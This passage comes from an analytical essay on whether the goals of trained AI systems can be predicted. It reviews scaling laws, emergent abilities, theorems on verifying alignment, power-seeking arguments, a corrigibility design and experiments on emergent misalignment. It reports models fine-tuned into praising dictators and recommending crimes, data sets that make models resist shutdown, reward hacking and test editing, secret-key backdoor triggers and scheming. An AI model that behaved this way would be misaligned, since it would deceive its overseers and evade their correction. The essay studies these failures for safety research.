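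The 2026 figures are therefore consistent with the scaling law, but they show that it is a mistake to extend a trend in loss over time as if methods and spending would stay the same. If researchers explain every departure from the law by saying that its constants have changed, though, no result could count against it. The law can be tested only when developers settle on a method, fit the constants on small models and forecast a large model's loss in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

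### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

People can't tell from a forecast of a language model's average error which tasks it will be able to do, such as writing programs or answering questions. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

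For example, Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps are a mirage created by researchers' choice of metric. Researchers usually count an answer as right only if every part is right. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to p of about 32%, 53% and 95%, which is a much more gradual improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which accuracy jumps while the probability of the correct tokens improves smoothly.

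The choice of metric also affects forecasts. On a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of model size, a line through the first two scores predicts about 32% for the largest model, while a line through the digit scores predicts that it will get nearly every digit right. The actual score of 80% is closer to the second prediction. This calculation is crude because it uses only two data points and a metric chosen in hindsight. Errors in carrying would also make the digits depend on one another. Still, it shows how a researcher who finds a smooth metric in advance might foresee an apparent jump.

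Schaeffer's team also deliberately produced seemingly emergent abilities in networks that process images by applying harsh metrics. But Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that performance on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, still jumps under the alternative metrics.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) argues that smooth metrics can mislead too. The Brier score, a popular one, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, but it still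 does no better than chance. The score may therefore improve smoothly before the model has any ability to answer the questions.

Du and colleagues plotted abilities against loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the tests. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved, even under continuous metrics. If that holds generally, developers can combine a known threshold with a scaling law to forecast when a model will acquire an ability. They can't do this for an ability that no model has yet shown, because they don't know its threshold. When OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

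Another explanation is that many apparent abilities depend on one general skill. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues' (2024) conclusion that such abilities are "not truly emergent" but result from memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If so, forecasters could concentrate on that skill, but they would still need to explain why it helps with some tasks much earlier than with others.

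The forecasts for GPT-4 were also mixed. OpenAI's researchers grouped programming problems by how hard smaller models had found them, and predicted GPT-4's success rate well for most groups, but it did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Another task asked models to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast partly because researchers have to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as the right one.

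On this evidence, the strong claim that new abilities are unpredictable in principle is wrong, and some of the best-known jumps are due in large part to how the tests were scored. But nobody has a reliable general method for predicting which ability will appear next.

### Is a sudden ability an emergent one?

Krakauer and colleagues object to how both sides use the word "emergence". They say emergence requires a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts it, so a sudden jump in test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. For example, a program may do nothing until its last line is written, and its performance then jumps without any emergence in their sense.

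Krakauer and colleagues reject the comparison between sudden new abilities in language models and freezing water. Water reorganises itself when physicists change one simple quantity, its temperature. "Scale" in a language model stands for an enormous amount of human text and billions of parameters that training adjusts one by one. If training puts an ability into a network piece by piece, it makes little sense to say the ability emerged from size. Krakauer and colleagues think researchers have to look for a reorganisation inside the network before they call a jump in ability a transition.

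Krakauer and colleagues discuss a possible case. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. A compact model of the board would meet the definition, because it would be a short description that predicts the network's moves. But a later study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence is weak that the network relies on the representation.

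Their standard is demanding, and a developer who wants to know whether the next model can break into computers will care about the jump whatever its cause. But the distinction matters for the complexity argument. If a goal emerged in a model in the strict sense, we could predict much of the model's behaviour from a short description of that goal, as we can for a chess program from "it plays to win". A goal spread over thousands of unrelated rules of thumb would not be emergent in this sense, and it would be much harder to forecast.

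### What a forecast of loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most detailed recent criticism of loss as a measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

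First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful work. These are Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A higher index means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
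| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third in capability. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Three Claude models with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in models that anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, capability rose about half as fast over time as it did among the best downloadable models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' own models.

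The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives some tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The third drawback Kaplan identifies is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, the E in the scaling law.

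These are objections to loss as a measure of what a model can do. Loss is an even poorer guide to what a model will pursue, partly because it is an average. Suppose that once in every 100,000 tokens of text, a programmer reports a failing test instead of secretly changing it. One model assigns the honest continuation a probability of 90% and another assigns it 10%. If their predictions are the same everywhere else, their losses differ by (ln 9)/100,000, or about 0.00002, which is a thousandth of the amount by which the loss of OpenAI's models fell in a typical year before 2026.

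Predicting an action also differs from being disposed to take it. A model that predicts text well must be able to continue the writing of both honest and dishonest people. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and developers measure pretraining loss without that stage. Researchers who study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour in many areas, also start with models that have finished pretraining.

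The success of scaling laws counts against the general claim that complex systems resist prediction, but has little bearing on the narrower claim about goals. Unexpected new abilities don't directly support the narrower claim either, because an ability is compatible with many goals. They are indirectly relevant because a new ability can reveal a difference between goals that used to produce the same behaviour. For example, a programming assistant whose goal is to pass tests may behave like one whose goal is to write correct code until it learns how to edit the tests.

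## Formal arguments about what can be known of an AI's goals

Some writers cite theorems from logic and computer science to argue that nobody can know, even in principle, what an advanced AI will pursue. Such a theorem supports the complexity argument only if it applies to real AI systems and concerns their goals.

### Checking every program

A question is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, is undecidable. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses Turing's result to prove that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will harm people.

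1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, which takes any program and correctly reports whether it will ever do harm.
2. Take any program P and input x. Write a new program that runs P on x in a harmless simulation and, if P stops, does something harmful.
3. Give the new program to the checker. The program is harmful if P stops on x and harmless otherwise.
4. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether P stops, for any P and x. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

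Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this reasoning to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to alignment, which it defines by a judge function that accepts or rejects each output. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which a single violation on any input makes a program misaligned.

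The theorem applies to a checker that must be right about every program. A checker that is allowed to return "don't know" can still be right about some programs. Suppose a program prints the square of any whole number it receives, and alignment means never printing a negative number. The program has infinitely many possible inputs, but one line of algebra proves that it is aligned.

Developers can also build systems that are easy to check. Suppose a programming assistant can change files only through a short gatekeeper program, which refuses every request to write outside one folder. An engineer can verify the gatekeeper without understanding the model behind it. Whatever the assistant's goal, it can't change other files through the gatekeeper. Melo and colleagues propose a general version, in which a judge function inspects every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. They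 concede that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

Melo and colleagues also point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation in a fixed number of steps. If its inputs are L bits long, a checker could try all 2^L of them. That is about a million inputs if L is 20, but about 10³⁰¹ if L is 1,000, so the check is often possible only in principle. An agent that runs such a network in a loop may never stop, so they recommend a counter that ends the loop.

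They go too far when they suggest that alignment becomes decidable for any AI that always halts. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs another program, P, for n steps, and misbehaves if P has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it is aligned on every input only if P never stops. For alignment to be decidable, the AI's inputs must be limited too. Today's language models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so strictly speaking they fall outside Rice's theorem, as Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment*. The practical question for these models is how long a check would take.

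### Hard in the worst case

In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Yao argues that verifying a policy's safety on every input could take longer than the age of the universe. The central result is that this problem is coNP-complete. One bad input proves a policy unsafe, but no known method can always confirm safety without work that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The proof converts a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true for every setting of its variables. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

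This result is about the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. Yao mentions quicksort, a method for sorting a list. For a million items it needs about 500 billion comparisons in the worst case but only about 25 million on average, so programmers use it anyway.

Yao replies that a capable AI with bad goals would search for edge cases, which makes every deployment a worst case. That is a reason to check every input, but the theorem is about how hard it is to check the worst policy. The theorem matters in practice only if developers end up with policies that are as hard to check as disguised formulas. Someone could deliberately build such a policy, and Yao describes one whose bad behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the trigger is as hard as breaking the cryptography. This is a serious concern about malicious developers, and perhaps about AI systems that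 design their successors, but the theorem gives no reason to expect such a policy from ordinary training. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and replies that general guarantees have to cover the worst case.

Agarwal argues that a verifier can meet any two of three requirements, but not all three: never certify a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish quickly. This is because verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is hard in the worst case, and because no finite number of tests can settle how a system behaves on infinitely many inputs.

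Agarwal illustrates the second reason with a system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish them. But a verifier who can read θ needs no tests, and one who can't could still test x = 0.05, where the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. The argument therefore applies to testers who can't look inside the system and don't know which inputs matter. People who test language models are often in that position, so they have good reason not to rely on test scores alone.

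Agarwal also trained a tiny network, with 129 adjustable numbers, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A fast method that never certifies a false claim confirmed this for up to 49% of the square, but not for 64% or more. The network got about 5% of the points on a test grid wrong, so the property may simply not have held everywhere in the square. Slower methods can settle such questions exactly for networks of moderate size.

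### Irreducible computation and known goals

A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to run it step by step. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues argue that advanced AI will be irreducible and that misalignment is therefore inevitable. They start from the claim that a truly general AI must be universal, meaning able to run any program. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. When an AI meets such statements, they argue, it will have to rely on rules of thumb or outside information, with unpredictable results. They conclude that no hierarchy of controls can guarantee full alignment, because any system of rules for constraining the AI will be incomplete in the same way.

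At most this establishes that nobody can predict everything a universal AI will do, which doesn't imply that nobody can predict its goals. Suppose a program lists all possible proofs in order of length and stops when it finds a proof of a certain statement. There is no general method for telling whether such a program will ever stop, but anyone who reads its few lines of code knows what it is searching for. The point about controls has a similar gap, because the gatekeeper in the earlier example can refuse to write outside a folder without settling every question in arithmetic.

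Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want many AI systems with different goals to keep one another in check. They reason that the probability of all of them turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, provided that developers give them unrelated objectives. But developers who can do that have much of the control over goals that, according to the argument, they lack. It is also not enough to avoid the case where all the systems are harmful. If each of five systems independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that all five are is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is harmful is 41%. The group's own experiments also suggest that the guardrails on proprietary models control part of their behaviour.

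The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld investigated whether a process that is irreducible in detail can be predictable on a large scale. In papers from 2004 and 2006, they coarse-grained elementary cellular automata, replacing each block of cells with a single cell, and looked for a rule that predicted the new cells without the old ones. They found such rules for some automata in each of Stephen Wolfram's four classes, which range from automata that quickly settle down to ones that look random or can run programs. These included rule 110, which can run any program.

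A small example shows how this works. Under the following rule, a random starting row produces patterns that look random.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We divide the row into blocks of three cells and label a block 1 if it is 111 and 0 otherwise. Three adjacent cells can all become 1 only if they and the cell on each side of them were already 1. If the first of the three became 1 because its pattern was 100, the second cell's pattern would begin with 00 and would have to be 001. The third cell's pattern would then begin with 01, and no such pattern produces a 1. Starting from 001 fails in the same way, so the only remaining pattern is 111.

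After three steps, a block is therefore 111 only if it and both of its neighbours were 111 at the start. The blocks follow a simple rule of their own, and each unbroken run of 111 blocks loses one block from each end every three steps. A run of 20 blocks disappears after exactly 30 steps, however complicated the cells around it are.

This coarse description ignores most of what the automaton does, as do some predictions about rule 110. For example, the sequence 01010 can never appear after the first step, which can be confirmed by checking the 128 possible sets of seven cells that might produce it. Knowing this is of little use to someone who wants the result of a program running on the automaton. Irreducibility doesn't prevent large-scale prediction, but the predictable features may not be the ones people care about. Whether an AI's goals are predictable depends on the AI, and no general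 theorem about irreducible systems can settle it.

### From unknown goals to bad goals

Even if people can't foresee an AI's goals, they need a probability distribution over possible goals to conclude that the goals will probably be bad. If there are 1,000 possible goals, 10 of them good, and all are equally likely, the chance of a good one is 1%. If training instead makes each good goal 500 times as likely as each bad one, the chance is about 83%.

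One argument in Yao's paper assumes that every function an AI could compute is equally likely. An AI that receives m yes-or-no inputs can face 2^m situations, and if it answers yes or no in each, there are 2^(2^m) possible functions. If m is 4 and only one function is safe, the chance that the AI is safe is one in 65,536. But the chance also depends on how safety is defined. If only three of the 16 situations are dangerous, and safety requires a particular answer in each of those three, the chance is one in eight.

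Yao also claims that the safe policies of a common type of neural network have zero volume in the space of possible settings, and offers a simulation as support. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 0.372% had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. That share is small but not zero. Testing such policies at random would turn up a safe one after about 270 attempts on average, and training is usually a far better way to search.

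Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) criticised reasoning of this kind in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They disputed the argument that a trained AI will probably be a schemer, which behaves well only to gain power later, because many more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to be sincere. They pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a network has learned the answers to 900. There are 2¹²⁴ (about 2 × 10³⁷) ways to answer the other 124, and only one is entirely right. A function chosen at random from those that fit the training data would do no better than guessing on new inputs, but trained networks often do much better.

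Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had defended a counting argument, replied that one should count programs and give simpler ones more weight, instead of counting functions equally. That is a better way to count, and it would explain why networks generalise. But the conclusion then depends on whether sincere or scheming programs are simpler for training to find. Belrose and Pope's objection is also limited, because refuting an argument that counts functions equally doesn't show that good goals are likely.

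Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such reasoning to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than assembling them at random. The human proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Similarly, developers start from existing systems and from data that people have produced, whereas a random draw from the space of neural networks would give an untrained network, which outputs nothing useful.

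Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's case for doom is essentially a counting argument. Their phrase "vanishingly unlikely" supports this reading, but their argument about proxies describes how training selects goals and doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. Gyges also concedes that human data contain values that are bad for people. So even if training favours goals related to human concerns, someone still has to find out which ones.

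In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to derive a conclusion about behaviour that holds for most goals. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. If the reward for each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutting down is best only a quarter of the time, so the AI usually does better by keeping its options open.

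Now suppose the developers add 0.5 to the reward for shutting down. Shutting down is then best 73% of the time. If the bonus went to one of the other three outcomes instead, shutting down would be best only about 9% of the time. Turner's theorem still holds, because it concerns most ways of rearranging rewards among outcomes, and three of the four possible placements of the bonus favour continuing. But developers don't place the bonus at random, so we can't use the theorem to work out how likely their AI is to resist shutdown. The theorem also applies to agents that always choose the outcome with the highest reward, which a trained network may not do.

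The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked in *Instrumental Divergence* how an AI would choose even if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other aims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly.

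A simple example reproduces the first tendency. Suppose an AI has three options, two that lead to known outcomes and a third that is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the values of all four outcomes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each known outcome is the best option 35% of the time and the coin toss 29%. This is a mild preference for known outcomes, and it would change if the AI's desires were not random.

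### Nayebi's barriers and guarantees

The computer scientist and neuroscientist Aran Nayebi has used similar mathematics to derive both limits on alignment and conditions under which one kind of safety is achievable. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as a conversation. N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives. For each objective, their estimates must differ by no more than ε, with a probability of failure below δ. Nayebi's main result is that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

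M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

The proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), starts with two agents who each hold a private random number and must agree on a scaled sum of the two. An agent that sends t bits can send only 2^t different messages, so the chance that the other's estimate is close enough is at most 2ε × 2^t, where ε is the tolerance for error. If ε is 0.01 and the allowed chance of failure, δ, is 0.1, they need at least six bits. Nayebi then multiplies this lower bound by the number of pairs of agents and by the number of objectives.

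Multiplying by the number of pairs overstates how many bits the agents must exchange in this example. They could all send their numbers to one agent, which would add them up and send back the total. The number of bits would then grow only slightly faster than N. The factor M is better justified, because the objectives in the proof are unrelated to one another, and Nayebi considers M the more important factor.

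Nayebi's conclusion that it is intractable to encode "all human values" holds only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own. A million objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01 give about 660 million bits, or some 80 megabytes, if we ignore constant factors. Human values are probably related closely enough that learning some of them helps with learning others.

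Nayebi's second barrier is more troubling in practice. Agents that learn by sampling need about 1/ν samples to detect a difference of size ν in what they expect, so they may need a million samples to discover that they disagree about a one-in-a-million event. Nayebi infers that some reward hacking, in which an AI earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, is inevitable when there are very many possible situations, and recommends concentrating tests on the situations where failure would be most dangerous.

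Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains the positive result. A corrigible AI accepts shutdown and correction. It doesn't stop people from pressing the off switch or try to get it pressed, it builds only corrigible successors, and it otherwise does its job. Nayebi first proves that if shutdown earns nothing and an AI can rewrite its own reward to a higher value, an AI that maximises a single ordinary reward will fail to be corrigible in at least one environment. The proposed design instead scores five things in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

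Suppose the five weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. The approval score is 1 if the AI waits and −1 if it acts on its own, so waiting gains it 2 × 10 = 20 points. Waiting can lose it at most 19 points (12 for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 2 for the task), so waiting is always best. The design works because it rewards deference directly and heavily, not because it avoids a single total, since the five scores still add up to one number.

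For one round of decisions, Nayebi proves that the probability of failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned scores and in the AI's planning. The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It depends on a discount factor γ, the weight the AI gives the next round relative to the present one. The safety margin for caution can't exceed the fourth weight, α₄, but it must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, and that sum is more than 4α₄. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, meaning the AI gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives the present one. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, it multiplies the error by 111 for three rounds and by about 1.1 billion for ten.

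Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every AI that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Nayebi argues that a randomised test can efficiently check safety over a fixed number of steps. However, the paper defines safety as a zero probability of violations, and such a test can only show that violations are rare. If 10,000 trials produce no violation, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. The test would also almost certainly miss a violation that only a secret password triggers.

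A reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of both papers, doubted that strict priorities would work in an AI that plans ahead, because such an AI can almost never be certain that its actions won't affect its first priority and so might never get to the others. Nayebi answered that the four safety scores test the present step and require no long forecast. The reader accepted that the mathematics achieves this, but said the challenge is to get an actual AI to be that short-sighted about the safety scores. The theorems assume an AI that already has these priorities, and developers would have to find out by experiment whether training can produce one.

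## What experiments show about predicting the goals of trained models

Proofs about the worst case don't show what training usually produces, so researchers study that by training models. In the most informative experiments, they change one thing about the training and compare the results, or ask people to forecast a result before seeing it. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples.

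### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known surprise is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The model apparently learned something about the kind of author who would write such code without a warning.

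The size of the effect depends on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% of the time on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The 6% figure is fairer because those questions weren't chosen for their answers.

Before publishing, Betley's team gave other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are much better evidence of surprise than the memories of people who already know the results. But this was the first result of its kind, so it can't show whether people will learn to predict later ones.

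OpenAI researchers soon found many triggers besides insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples to copy.

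In other models, training on insecure code often has no clear effect on alignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 openly available models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They did this twice for each model, using different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings and scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much insecure code lowered the scores of the five models that had a clear effect in at least one run.

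| Model | Parameters | Drop, first seed | Drop, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (could be chance) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (could be chance) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (could be chance) | 1.00 |

Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a clear effect with both seeds. Nobody could have worked out from the training data alone which models would be affected. But the score moved in the same direction in all ten runs of these five models, and the seed changed only how far it moved. If training were chaotic with respect to goals, we would expect the direction to vary with the seed too. This is a coarse test, since a single score can only go up or down.

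Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have prevented the misalignment while keeping most of what the model had learned. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also finds the effect fragile. It reports that much of the apparent success of a few good examples in quickly curing misaligned models depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Emergent misalignment is easier to prevent because of such details, but also harder to predict.

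### The same change inside different models

Wang and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. Of 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning and strengthened each one to see how the model's behavior changed. The most influential feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

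This suggests that training on bad car advice strengthens a villain character the model learned in pretraining, along with that character's other bad habits. In pretraining, a model learns to continue the words of many kinds of character, and a villain is more likely than a conscientious assistant to give bad advice about cars. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for the text that best matched these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

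Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before the harmful training. He ran identical responses through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, describing the speaker first as reckless and then as careful, and recorded the difference in internal activity. The differences largely overlapped across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed this pattern from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to the original model, up to 45.4% of answers were misaligned. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so this is not yet a usable remedy.

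Separately trained models also change in similar ways. Nadaf compared models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their internal activity had shifted in directions with a similarity of 0.90, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones would score about 0.11. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on the same three subjects gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. The theory that models learn a few common proxies predicts such similar results from different data, while the theory that their goals are unforeseeable does not.

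There are reasons for caution. Nadaf tested only one model, and Betley's control failed when Nadaf ran it. The control, insecure code for a security course, produced 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the ordinary insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that different data sets left GPT-4o with different mixtures of bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad effects as still contested.

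### Warnings before and during training

A shared internal direction is useful to forecasters only if they can read it in advance. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic.

1. Choose a trait, such as flattery. Prompt the model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and subtract its average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. The result is the trait's persona vector.
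2. Take the proposed training examples and measure how strongly their responses activate the vector.
3. Let the untrained model answer the same prompts, and measure its own responses in the same way.
4. If the training responses score much higher than the model's own, expect training to strengthen the trait.

The method can flag single examples as well as whole data sets, so developers can remove the worst examples before training. It predicts changes in a model's character without simulating the training. But someone must first name the trait, so a developer who checks only for flattery, dishonesty and malice will get no warning about other traits.

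Wang and colleagues found a warning sign that appears after training but before ordinary tests reveal a problem. They trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on their test. Models began to fail the test at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems, and that model also scored 0% for misalignment.

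Forecasts for individual questions are also possible, though less accurate. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each test question lies from the training data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a question was to the training data, the more misaligned the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, but this distance did not predict how misalignment would shift when they perturbed the set-up. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's activity before fine-tuning to predict its scores on individual questions afterwards, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. At least half remains unexplained, but on a strong reading of the complexity argument, almost none of the variation should be predictable.

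### Forecasting contests between people and models

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its authors, argued in a 2023 essay that complex systems are hard to control. The team wrote programs that search for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour in a way that readers of the data would not expect. Each data set has about 150 questions and answers. A model trained on one set of everyday questions responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies. The search found 6,575 such data sets for eight behaviours, including recommending drunk driving and resisting shutdown.

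The team then showed 64 of the data sets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, the team had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. Many data sets cause more than one behaviour, so the team scored the predictions in two ways.

| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the data caused | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
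|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 | 86% | 57% |
| Someone who always answers "resisting shutdown" | about 67% | 12.5% |

The last row is a simple baseline that always guesses that a data set made the model more likely to resist shutdown, which was true of 67% of the data sets by the team's own figures. The human experts did slightly worse than this baseline on the first score. GPT-5.6 beat it by 19 points and did far better than chance on the stricter score. The side effects were therefore largely predictable from the data, but people predicted them poorly.

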